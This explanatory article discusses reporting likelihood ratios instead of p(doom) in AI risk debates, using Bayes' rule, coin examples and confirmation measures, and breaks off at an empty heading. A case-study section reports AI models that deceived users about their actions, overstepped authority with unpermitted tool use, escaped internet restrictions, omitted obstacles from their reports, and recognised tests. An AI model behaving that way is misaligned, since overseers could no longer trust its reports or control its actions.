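# Reporting likelihood ratios instead of posteriors in AI risk debates

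## What a likelihood ratio is, and why some would report it instead of p(doom)

People who debate the dangers of advanced AI often summarise their view as p(doom), the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Their estimates vary widely; in one forecasting project, the worried camp put p(doom) at 20% and the sceptical camp at 0.12%. Each estimate combines what a person believed at the start with how far the evidence has since moved them, and a reader who sees only the estimate cannot separate the two. Some writers on probability therefore want people to report the effect of the evidence on its own, as a likelihood ratio.

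### The odds form of Bayes' rule

The likelihood ratio comes from Bayes' rule, which specifies how a belief should change when new evidence arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, illustrates the rule with a murder in a dialogue about scientific statistics. The only suspects are Professor Plum and Miss Scarlet, and their criminal records make Plum twice as likely to be the killer. This starting belief is the prior, the probability a person gives to a hypothesis before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. Then it turns out that the victim was poisoned. If Plum committed a murder, there is a 10% chance that he would use poison; for Scarlet the chance is 60%. These figures are likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence assuming that a given hypothesis is true. People often confuse a likelihood with the probability of the hypothesis itself, which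 here would mean mistaking the 60% for the chance that Scarlet did it. The two likelihoods don't have to add up to 100%, because each assumes a different murderer.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Plum starts at odds of 2 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its likelihood under another, here 10% for Plum over 60% for Scarlet, or one sixth. Multiplying Plum's starting odds by one sixth gives odds of 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25% for Plum and leaves 75% for Scarlet. These probabilities after the evidence are called posteriors.

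For any hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$, the same step reads:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior probability of $H$ as $P(H) \times P(E \mid H) / P(E)$, and the same formula with "not $H$" in place of $H$ gives the posterior probability of not $H$. Dividing the first by the second cancels $P(E)$, the overall probability of the evidence, often the hardest term to estimate.

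Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters. If the chances of poison had been 1% and 6%, Plum's probability would still have ended at 25%. Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's probabilities, however dramatic it is.

### Two people and a coin

The case for trading ratios between people goes back to Salamon and Rayhawk's post *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* on the blog Overcoming Bias. It starts from the common habit of averaging beliefs, where one person thinks something 80% likely, another thinks it 60% likely, and after talking they both settle on 70%. The post gives an example where this habit goes badly wrong.

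Jane and James want to know whether a coin is fair. Both start with a 20% probability that it is unfair, and both know that an unfair coin would land heads 75% of the time. Each flips it five times in private and updates perfectly. Jane ends up with a 65% probability that the coin is unfair, and James with 39%. The average is 52%, but the starting point and final probabilities are enough to work out that Jane saw five heads and James saw four heads and a tail.

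| | Flips | Likelihood if unfair | Likelihood if fair | Ratio | Posterior, from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 5 heads | 23.7% | 3.1% | 7.6 | 65% |
| James | 4 heads, 1 tail | 7.9% | 3.1% | 2.5 | 39% |
| Both | 9 heads, 1 tail | 1.9% | 0.1% | 19 | 83% |

(The likelihoods are for one particular order of heads and tails. Counting every order in which James could have got his single tail would multiply both of his likelihoods by five and leave the ratio alone.)

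The prior odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 7.6 and 2.5, or 19 in total, gives odds of a little under 5 to 1, which is a probability of 83%. This is the right answer, and it is higher than either Jane's or James's probability. Averaging fails because it lets James's 39% pull Jane's probability down, even though his flips also favoured the unfair coin and had raised his own probability from 20%. His evidence was just weaker than hers.

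Multiplying the two final opinions does not work either. Jane's posterior odds are about 1.9 and James's about 0.63, so their product is 1.2, or 55%. This is too low because it counts the scepticism in the prior twice, once through each of them. People can combine their evidence correctly only if they leave the prior out until the end. The post makes the same point about test scores. An examiner who knows that very high scores are partly luck might mark an 800 down to 770 as the best guess about the candidate's real ability, which may be sound for a single test. If the candidate then scores 800 on two retests, the evidence supports a higher guess, but someone who receives three scores that the examiner has already marked down will guess too close to the average.

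Jane and James did not need ratios in the coin example, because each knew the other's prior and could work backwards from the posterior. If James had not known Jane's prior, her 65% would have been of little use to him, since reaching 65% takes a ratio of less than 2 from a prior of 50% but more than 7 from a prior of 20%. Reporting the ratio therefore helps most when people don't know one another's priors, which is mostly the case in arguments about AI.

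The multiplication is also valid only if Jane and James made separate flips. If they had watched the same five flips and each reported a ratio, the product would count those flips twice. *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* warns that people who multiply ratios from overlapping evidence may lead one another to unjustifiably extreme beliefs.

### From the coin to p(doom)

Another of the post's examples is closer to the AI debate. Person A has met Jack and thinks he is amazing. Person B guesses that Jack is moderately but not extremely able. If B knows Jack well, A should think less of Jack. But if B has seen only a little of Jack's work, found it brilliant, and stayed cautious because most people are not brilliant, B's evidence should raise A's opinion. A therefore cannot tell from B's verdict alone whether to think more or less of Jack.

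A p(doom) of 10% has the same ambiguity. Three people could all give that figure and mean very different things by it:

| Prior | Likelihood ratio | Posterior | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 | 10% | Strong evidence moved a person who began as a firm sceptic |
| 10% | 1 | 10% | The person has seen nothing that bears on the question |
| 50% | 1/9 | 10% | Reassuring evidence moved a person who began very worried |

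Suppose a reader has a prior of 1% and has not yet seen what any of the three has seen. Accepting the sceptic's ratio of 111 would raise the reader's probability to 53%, accepting the ratio of 1 would leave it at 1%, and accepting the ratio of one ninth would lower it to about 0.1%. Because the three published figures are identical, the reader needs the ratio, or the prior from which to calculate it, to know which way to update. The proposal's promise for AI risk is that people could see whether they disagree about the evidence or about the prior, and could use one another's evidence without also adopting one another's priors.

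Nate Soares and Yudkowsky have similarly proposed that scientific journals replace p-values with likelihoods. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if some "null" hypothesis, such as that a coin is fair, is true. By convention, a value under 5% counts as significant. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a coin lands heads five times and then tails. If the experimenter had planned exactly six flips, the p-value is 22%. If the experimenter had planned to flip until the first tail, it is 3%. Whether the same flips count as significant therefore depends on when the experimenter planned to stop. The likelihood ratio between a coin with a 5/6 chance of heads and a fair coin is 4.3 under either plan.

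Yudkowsky also says that papers should not report posteriors: "Not posteriors, never posteriors." He argues that no experimenter knows all the relevant evidence, since somebody else may have published data the experimenter has never heard of. The experimenter should therefore report a likelihood and leave the final probability to whoever can combine all the evidence. The same reasoning applies well to AI. An engineer who runs safety tests on a model knows those tests in detail but may have no special insight into geopolitics or the history of technology, which also go into a p(doom).

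The objectivity of Jane's example does not carry over so easily to AI risk. Anyone can raise 0.75 to the fifth power and get Jane's likelihood, but no such formula gives the probability of a particular test result in a world that is heading for an AI catastrophe. Both likelihoods are somebody's judgement, and two careful people may differ over the ratio about as much as they differ over the prior. Reporting the ratio still narrows the argument to one observation, but it would be a mistake to treat the ratio as the part of p(doom) that is fact rather than opinion.

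A large ratio can also mislead when someone reports it alone. Yudkowsky points out that after twenty flips of a fair coin, the hypothesis that the coin was rigged to produce exactly that sequence beats the fair-coin hypothesis by about a million to one. Nobody should believe it, because there are about a million possible sequences and nobody singled this one out beforehand, so its tiny prior cancels the large ratio. A story of AI catastrophe fitted to last month's headlines would get a high ratio in the same way. Readers therefore need to know whether a hypothesis was written down before or after the evidence came in.

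### A case to work with: GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, internal testing had found that the model did not meet the company's standards for safety and alignment (roughly, how far a model does what people want of it). Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports an interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully which actions it had taken. It also overstepped its authority by continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. It had improved on "model laziness",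 the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds.

The decision is easy to confuse with another event of the same month. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI then paused work with its most capable models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, according to OpenAI, this agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

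OpenAI planned to keep the base of the shelved model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It had resumed its paused training after cutting the models off from the internet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such releases on his blog, quotes the new model's system card (the safety document published alongside a model) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI found that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which resembles a fault Jain described in GPT-6.1. OpenAI also saw more signs that the model could recognise when it was being tested, which makes good test results harder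 to interpret.

It is not obvious which way this should move anyone's p(doom). One person may see a newer model that deceives more than the older one, and think that this is how a road to catastrophe would look. Another may see tests that worked and a company that gave up a launch because of them, and think that a world which copes with AI would look like that. Neither has yet given a likelihood ratio. To give one, a person would have to:

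1. Choose the number to report: the ratio itself, its logarithm or a range, with a clear statement of which hypothesis is on top.
2. Define the hypotheses, given that "AI causes a catastrophe" covers everything from a takeover by deceptive systems to a terrorist's use of an obedient one.
3. State the observation (the test results, OpenAI's decision to shelve the model, or the press reports of both) and list what the prior already includes, such as the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer.
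4. Judge how probable the observation is under each hypothesis.
5. Combine the ratio with those for other evidence, such as the incident of 20 September, without counting anything twice, and set out the pieces so that others can check them.
6. Compare ratios with someone who disagrees, and where possible say in advance how far a future result would move each of them.
7. Present the outcome to readers who start from 0.1% as well as to those who start from 50%.

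## Choosing which number to report

Someone who reads about GPT-6.1 Astra and wants to report how much the news changed their view of AI risk could publish their new p(doom), a likelihood ratio (how strongly the news supports the idea that AI will cause a catastrophe), or both. Some researchers would rather they published no probability at all. People who disagree about these options are often answering different questions. The statistician Richard Royall distinguished three: what the evidence shows, what to believe, and what to do.

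### Evidence, belief and action

The likelihood ratio is an answer to Royall's question about what the evidence shows. It rests on the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking set out in 1965 and which Royall and the statistician A. W. F. Edwards later defended. Under this law, evidence favours hypothesis A over hypothesis B if the evidence is more probable under A than under B. Many supporters add that the likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours A. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* notes that the philosopher Elliott Sober sees the law at work in some of the greatest achievements of science, including Darwin's case for common ancestry and Eddington's eclipse observations in support of Einstein.

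Evidence can favour a hypothesis that we should not believe. A bloody glove favours the hypothesis that a suspect is guilty, but a juror who also knows of a trustworthy alibi should not believe it. Likelihoodists hold that science should report evidence in this comparative form and are content to leave the verdict to others. The textbook chapter *Likelihoods* quotes two of them, Taper and Lele, as writing "We do not care what you believe." They care about what a scientist can show. Royall objected to measures that depend on a prior because the prior is usually unknown or personal, so scientists can do little with such measures when they talk to one another.

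*Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* makes this claim to objectivity precise. It considers a group of people who hold every possible prior, but who agree on the likelihoods and all know that either A or B is true. The paper proves that evidence raises everyone's confidence in A exactly when it is more probable under A than under B. People who disagree wildly about p(doom) could therefore still agree on which way a test result points, as long as they share the two likelihoods. The paper proves this equivalence only for simple hypotheses, which fix the probability of every possible observation, as "this coin lands heads 75% of the time" does. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a critical post on a blog about the philosophy of statistics, objects to the same restriction. "AI causes a catastrophe" is not a simple hypothesis, so its ratio depends partly on how probable a person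 thinks each kind of catastrophe is.

The case for reporting the posterior is that decisions depend on it. Suppose a government could buy a precaution that would certainly prevent an AI catastrophe and would cost 5% as much as the catastrophe. Buying it makes sense if the probability of catastrophe without it is above 5%. Now suppose new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of catastrophe. An official who started at 0.1% ends at 1% and should still refuse. An official who started at 1% ends at 9% and should now buy, while one who started at 10% should have bought already. All three accept the same ratio, so it cannot settle the decision by itself. The ratio needed to bring an official to the threshold is the odds at the threshold divided by the official's prior odds, which is 53 for a prior of 0.1% and 5.2 for a prior of 1%.

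Yudkowsky's rule against reporting posteriors suits journals better than advisers, because a minister who has to decide this week needs a final probability. Posteriors also help predict how a person will behave, and outsiders can sometimes check them. If someone puts their chance of being murdered within a year at 62%, a listener can object from the murder rate alone. AI catastrophe has no such rate, so a p(doom) is much harder to check this way.

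### Measures of support and how they disagree

Confirmation theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how evidence supports hypotheses, offers many ways to measure support. Four of the main ones are:

- the difference, $P(H \mid E) - P(H)$, or how many points the probability rose;
- the ratio of posterior to prior, $P(H \mid E) / P(H)$;
- the likelihood ratio, $P(E \mid H) / P(E \mid \text{not } H)$;
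- the weight of evidence, which is the statistician I. J. Good's name for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In base 2 the unit is the bit.

All four agree on whether the evidence supports a hypothesis. They disagree about how much, and even about which of two updates is larger:

| Probability of the hypothesis | Difference | Posterior ÷ prior | Likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
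| 1% to 5% | 0.04 | 5 | 5.2 | 2.4 bits |
| 50% to 90% | 0.4 | 1.8 | 9 | 3.2 bits |
| 90% to 99% | 0.09 | 1.1 | 11 | 3.5 bits |

The move from 1% to 5% is the largest of the three by the ratio of posterior to prior and the smallest by every other measure. The likelihood ratio ranks the moves in the opposite order from that ratio, and the difference between posterior and prior is largest for the middle row. If two people both moved from 1% to 5%, and one described the change as "four points" and the other as "five times as likely", a listener might think that only the second had learned something important.

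Each measure has a natural use. Multiplying the difference between posterior and prior by the harm at stake gives the change in expected harm, which a policymaker may care about most. The ratio of posterior to prior matches how doctors describe a habit that doubles the risk of a disease. Problems arise when an author relies on one measure without saying so. Fitelson showed in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity* (1999) that many arguments in confirmation theory have this problem, and that their conclusions depend on which measure the author chose.

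A standard example is the problem of irrelevant conjunction, which Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) discuss. Suppose evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis from 10% to 50%. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as that a particular coin will land heads next Tuesday, halves both figures, so the longer hypothesis goes from 5% to 25%. Most people feel that the evidence supports the longer hypothesis less. The difference between posterior and prior matches this intuition, falling from 0.4 to 0.2, as does the likelihood ratio, which falls from 9 to 6.3. The ratio of posterior to prior is 5 in both cases, so irrelevant details don't lower it. Stories of how AI might destroy the world tend to contain a lot of details, and using that ratio would make an elaborate story look as well supported as a plain one.

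### The likelihood ratio against relative belief

Hawthorne and Fitelson report that Fitelson finds strong grounds for preferring the likelihood ratio. Its most useful property for people who want to exchange evidence is that it does not change when the prior changes. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 takes a person from 1% to 8.3%, from 50% to 90%, or from 90% to 98.8%. The ratio of posterior to prior in these cases is 8.3, 1.8 and 1.1, respectively. For someone who starts at 50%, the posterior-to-prior ratio can never exceed 2, however strong the evidence, because no probability can exceed 100%.

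The likelihood ratio also treats a hypothesis and its opposite alike. If the odds of catastrophe rise ninefold, the odds of avoiding one fall to a ninth of what they were. But when the probability of catastrophe rises from 1% to 5%, a pessimist can correctly say that it has quintupled, and an optimist that the probability of avoiding one has fallen by about a twenty-fifth.

Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, uses measurement theory to argue for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Some scales only rank things, while on others, such as a thermometer's, equal steps mean the same thing everywhere. Vassend shows that if a measure of support must have equal steps, the conditions that naturally follow lead to this logarithm and rule out rival measures.

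It is not obvious that evidential support can be measured on a scale with equal steps, or even that it is always a number. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* points out that evidence E may raise one reasonable person's confidence more than evidence F does, and another's less, and questions whether any argument shows that one of them must be wrong. The law of likelihood may still apply without exact numbers. Huang, in a doctoral thesis at Durham, uses it to explain how linguists reconstruct the sounds of lost ancestor languages, where likelihoods can be compared only roughly. AI risk is probably closer to historical linguistics than to coin flipping, so someone who can say only that an observation favours catastrophe by a factor of between 1 and 3 should report that range, not a more precise number.

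The most developed case against the likelihood ratio comes from the statistician Michael Evans and his colleagues. In *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength*, Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans (2023) start from what they call the principle of evidence, that data are evidence for a hypothesis if they raise its probability and against it if they lower it. They prefer to measure evidence by the ratio of posterior to prior, which they call the relative belief ratio. The Bayes factor, which extends the likelihood ratio to hypotheses that may bundle several scenarios, equals the relative belief ratio of the hypothesis divided by that of its opposite. Since one of these always rises when the other falls, they see no point in comparing the two.

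*Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* objects that Royall's approach has no clear cut-off between evidence for a hypothesis and evidence against it. In one of its examples, someone finds a white metal near a tin mine, and it burns bluish-white. This favours cerium, which burns blue, over cadmium, which burns red. But tin burns bluish-white, so the metal is almost certainly tin, and the probability of cerium should go down. Similarly, a month of quiet, uneventful deployment might favour "terrorists misuse AI" over "AI systems seize power" while making both less likely. Comparing each hypothesis with its negation avoids this problem, because a ratio above 1 then always means that the evidence made the hypothesis more likely.

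Their argument from robustness is harder to apply to AI. They calculate how much each measure changes when the prior changes slightly, and find that a Bayes factor of 9 changes proportionally ten times as much as the relative belief ratio. But they hold the prior of the hypothesis itself at 50% and vary only how the other 50% is spread over the alternatives, whereas people debating AI disagree most about the prior of the hypothesis itself. If only that prior changes, the Bayes factor stays the same, while the relative belief ratio can fall from 8.3 to 1.1, as in the example above. Part of the relative belief ratio's apparent stability also comes from its ceiling, since it cannot exceed 2 when the prior is 50%.

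Al-Labadi and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that no ratio, including theirs, is enough on its own to show how strong the evidence is. The rigged-coin hypothesis in the first section had a ratio of about a million to one and still deserved no belief. They would measure strength by how firmly a person should believe what the evidence indicates, which requires a posterior, so they report both the ratio and the posterior.

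Reporting both the likelihood ratio and the posterior takes little extra effort, because any two of the prior, the likelihood ratio and the posterior determine the third. Someone could write, "I started at 5%, I think this news is twice as likely if we are heading for a catastrophe as if we are not, and I am now at 9.5%." A reader who finds 5% absurd can apply the factor of two to another prior, much as a court can use a forensic expert's account of the evidence to form its own view of guilt. Readers who want to know what the writer would do can look at the 9.5%.

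### Counting in bits

The weight of evidence holds the same information as the likelihood ratio, but a person can add weights instead of multiplying ratios. In the coin example from the first section, Jane's five heads had a ratio of 7.6, or 2.9 bits, and James's flips had a ratio of 2.5, or 1.3 bits. The prior odds of 1 to 4 are minus 2 bits. The total is a little under 2.3 bits, or odds of 4.8 to 1, which is the same 83% as before. One bit doubles the odds, so it raises a probability of 1% to 2%, 20% to 33%, or 50% to 67%. Evidence against the hypothesis has a negative weight.

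One person might think the news that GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved is twice as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, and another might think it half as probable. If catastrophe is in the numerator of the likelihood ratio, its base-2 logarithm is plus one bit for the first person and minus one bit for the second, so they differ by two bits on this evidence whatever their p(doom). The sign is meaningless unless they say which hypothesis is in the numerator.

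Bits entered the AI debate mainly through "Death with Dignity", a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky suggested that people judge their work by how much it improves humanity's log-odds of survival (the logarithm of the odds). One commenter who disagreed with most of the post liked this suggestion, because people with very different views of AI should find it easier to agree that something reduces the risk by one bit than that it halves the risk.

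Suppose one researcher puts the risk at 20% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%, and then somebody solves an important problem in alignment. The researcher might drop to 10% and Yudkowsky to 98%. The researcher's estimate has halved, while Yudkowsky's has fallen by about 1%. In log-odds, though, the falls are 1.2 bits and 1.0 bits, so they nearly agree about how much the breakthrough helped and disagree about how high the risk was to begin with. Another participant compared the situation to picking a combination lock in the dark. Learning which of ten possible digits comes first is worth 3.3 bits of progress, whether the lock has three dials or ten.

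But this is a claim about actions, and it doesn't automatically apply to evidence. It also needs an assumption about how research turns into safety, which one participant supplied. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of research passes some unknown threshold $T$, and that the quality achieved follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with mean $m$ and spread $s$. The log-odds of success are then $(m - T)/s$, so a given increase in $m$ adds the same amount wherever the threshold lies. This isn't true of a normal distribution, where raising the mean by half a standard deviation gives 1.2 bits to someone who thinks success is a coin toss and 1.8 bits to someone who starts at 1%. The optimist and the pessimist can also disagree about whether a breakthrough was real, and reporting bits keeps that question separate from their priors but doesn't answer it.

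### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that probability itself is the wrong tool. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You could say that the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, based on the sides you have seen. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides definitely have no star, so up to four could have one, and the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents ignorance, which a single probability of 1/3 does not show.

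Lohn applies this to experts by splitting each view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (Belief), certainty that it will not, and ignorance, which together add up to one. The probability is Belief divided by the sum of the first two parts. In a study that Lohn cites, a concerned group put the risk of extinction at 0.25 and a sceptical group put it at 0.001, a 250-fold gap. Both groups could have the same Belief of 0.0005. The sceptics might be 0.4995 certain that there will be no catastrophe, and the concerned group only 0.0015 certain, with the rest of each view being ignorance. The two groups would then agree on the case for catastrophe and disagree on the case against it. Nobody knows whether this is true of the actual groups, because nobody asked them. Lohn recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome, as well as how probable they think it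 is.

A defender of probability can answer that the die doesn't need a new theory. If each unseen side has a star with probability $q$, the probability of rolling a star is $(1 + 3q)/6$. Setting $q$ to 0, 1/3 and 1 gives Lohn's three answers. Here Belief and Plausibility are the lowest and highest probabilities a person could reach by varying the prior for the unseen sides, though Lohn warns that they don't always work as bounds when sources conflict. Someone who must bet on the star still has to choose a price between 1/6 and 4/6.

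Combining experts' estimates is a bigger problem. Lohn takes two experts whose figures for catastrophe are 15% and 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% count as ignorance, the combined Belief is 0.32 and the Plausibility is 1. If they count as evidence against catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 0.042 for both Belief and Plausibility, while Yager's rule gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn concedes that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have more practice estimating. Lohn also wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities.

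The figure of 0.042 agrees with Bayes' theorem only if both experts started from 50%. If they started from 1% and separate evidence raised them to 15% and 20%, their likelihood ratios were about 17 and 25, and the combined probability is 81%. Multiplying the experts' final opinions repeats the mistake from the coin example, but with a much larger error.

Lohn's two extra questions are still worth keeping because they address a weakness of the likelihood ratio. A total ratio of 1 could mean that a person has seen no relevant evidence, or that strong evidence for catastrophe and equally strong evidence against it have cancelled out. Reporting the ratios for and against separately shows readers which it is.

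### Objections to p(doom) as a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to any use of these probabilities in policy. They accept that a person can, in principle, put a probability on a unique event, but argue that a government that restricts something, such as the open release of AI models, owes the people who lose out a justification. Insurers can base their estimates on past accidents, and astronomers can combine thousands of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a large one. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither a set of similar past events nor a tested theory, so they rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100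 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%.

Track records don't help much either, because a forecaster could overstate every tiny risk a hundredfold without being noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows an event's true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

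This objection also applies to likelihood ratios. An observation can test the overall probability that someone gave it, which combines its likelihoods under catastrophe and no catastrophe. It cannot test either likelihood separately, because nobody yet knows which hypothesis is true. Ratios would, however, test another of the essay's claims. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that so little evidence bears on AI extinction that forecasts mostly reflect people's priors. If they are right, forecasters' honest ratios would be close to 1. They wrote before the incidents of 2026, which have given forecasters more evidence to update on, so the claim needs checking again.

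A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it's hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why policies should not also have to work if the risk is high. Sometimes no policy meets both conditions. The precaution in the earlier example is a waste of money at 0.1% and a bargain at 10%, and a government that declines to buy it is acting as though the probability were low. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that forecasters explain their process and evidence seems right whichever side one takes, and publishing a prior and a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence would partly meet it.

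Yudkowsky, whose estimates are among the most pessimistic, also dislikes the question. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he complains that people trade these numbers like "some sort of weird astrological sign". He says that people with the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen, that most of them lack the training to express such a number meaningfully, and that forcing rough intuitions into numbers may damage one's thinking. He also wants the probability of doom given a particular action, which a single p(doom) doesn't provide. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, also declines to give a number because the habit of asking makes off-the-cuff numbers seem more important than they are.

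Most replies to that post sympathize with the complaint but doubt the remedy. One reader asked whose policy Yudkowsky had in mind, since a treaty is very different from a rule inside one company. Others noted that policies reduce a risk but rarely prevent it entirely. Several defended numbers because they are clear, because people can check them for consistency, and because anyone working to prevent an AI takeover has to compare its probability under different plans. They would fix a vague p(doom) by naming the event and the conditions, and by giving a range if a single number isn't possible.

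A likelihood ratio deals with some of Yudkowsky's complaints. It's harder to use as a badge, since it describes one observation and not a person, and it exposes part of the model behind a number. But it doesn't show how an action would change the risk, which an official deciding whether to buy a precaution needs to know. One commenter on the post asked for something very close to a ratio: "Don't tell me what it is. What would change your p(doom)?" To answer, a person has to name an observation and estimate how probable it is both with and without a catastrophe ahead. That requires two estimates where p(doom) requires one, and people who aren't trained to estimate p(doom) won't be trained to make these estimates either.

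## Defining the hypotheses when "AI catastrophe" covers many scenarios

To give a likelihood ratio for the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, a person has to estimate how probable the news would be if AI were going to cause a catastrophe. That probability depends on the kind of catastrophe. Reports of deceptive models are quite likely in a world where deceptive AI systems later seize power, but a terrorist could make a weapon with a model that never deceives anyone. "AI causes a catastrophe" is a composite hypothesis, meaning it can come true in several ways, and so is "AI does not cause a catastrophe".

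In the coin example from the first section, Jane's five heads had a ratio of 7.6 only because she knew an unfair coin lands heads 75% of the time. If "unfair" had meant only "not fair", her ratio would have depended on how biased she thought unfair coins were. Someone who thinks they all land heads 90% of the time would get 19 from the same five flips, and someone who thinks every probability of heads from 0% to 100% is equally likely would get 5.3. A likelihood ratio is independent of priors only when both hypotheses fully specify how probable the evidence is.

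### Averaging over scenarios

Suppose a catastrophe can come about through scenarios $C_1, C_2, \dots$, and a good outcome through scenarios $G_1, G_2, \dots$, and that these scenarios don't overlap and leave nothing out. The probability of the evidence given a catastrophe is then an average over the catastrophic scenarios, which counts the probable ones more heavily. The same goes for the good outcomes. Dividing one average by the other gives the Bayes factor:

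$$\text{Bayes factor} = \frac{w_1 P(E \mid C_1) + w_2 P(E \mid C_2) + \dots}{v_1 P(E \mid G_1) + v_2 P(E \mid G_2) + \dots}$$

The weight $w_1$ is the probability of scenario $C_1$ given that some catastrophe happens, so the $w$'s add up to 1. The $v$'s are the corresponding weights for the good outcomes. Posterior odds still equal prior odds times this factor, and the factor doesn't depend on p(doom) itself, since doubling the probability of every catastrophic scenario leaves the $w$'s unchanged. But the weights are priors too, and two people with the same p(doom) can disagree about them.

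In *Bayes Factors*, a standard review of the method, Kass and Raftery (1995) note that the Bayes factor is a plain likelihood ratio only if neither hypothesis leaves anything unspecified. Otherwise a prior within each hypothesis is necessary, which they say "may be considered both good and bad." These priors bring in other information, but they are hard to set without it. In one of their examples, biologists testing whether two groups of bacteria had the same proportion of mutants had data on 12 other strains showing how much such proportions tend to differ, which gave them some idea of what "not the same" would look like. There are no comparable data on other civilisations that built advanced AI, so the weights on different catastrophe scenarios in a p(doom) are mostly judgement.

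### Two readers who agree on every likelihood

The figures in this example are illustrative. The evidence is a report that a new model deceived its testers. Readers X and Y agree on how probable such a report is in each of six scenarios, but they weight the scenarios differently:

| Scenario | Likelihood of the report | X's weight | Y's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: takeover by misaligned AI | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
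| Catastrophe: people misuse AI | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Catastrophe: gradual loss of control | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Good outcome: alignment is easy | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Good outcome: AI progress is slow | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Good outcome: alignment is hard but solved | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

For X, the report has an average likelihood of 0.82 if there is a catastrophe and 0.39 if there isn't, so the Bayes factor is 2.1 in favour of catastrophe. For Y, the averages are 0.58 and 0.79, so the factor is 0.73 and the same report is evidence against catastrophe. Y thinks that if things go well, it will probably be because researchers solved a hard problem, and that models would often deceive their testers in that world too.

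Most of this disagreement is about the good outcomes. If X adopted only Y's weights for those, X's factor would fall from 2.1 to 1.04. Adopting only Y's weights for the catastrophes would lower it to 1.5. People who argue about p(doom) tend to describe the catastrophe in detail and say little about what they expect to see if things go well, but here the weights on the good outcomes affect the factor more.

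Y would also make a serious mistake by borrowing X's factor. If Y starts with a p(doom) of 20%, Y's own factor lowers it to 15.5%, while X's would raise it to 34%. By multiplying by 2.1, Y would adopt X's view that takeover is the main danger and that alignment, if it works, will probably be easy. A single Bayes factor therefore doesn't let people use one another's evidence without adopting one another's priors, contrary to the claim in the first section.

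In this example, though, priors affect the Bayes factor much less than they affect the posterior. A weighted average can't fall outside the range of the values being averaged, so whatever weights a reader chooses, the factor stays between 0.56 (0.5/0.9) and 3 (0.9/0.3). Two readers who accept these likelihoods can therefore differ by at most 2.4 bits over the report's Bayes factor, while the worried and sceptical camps from the first section, at 20% and 0.12%, differ by 7.7 bits over p(doom).

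### Rules that do without weights

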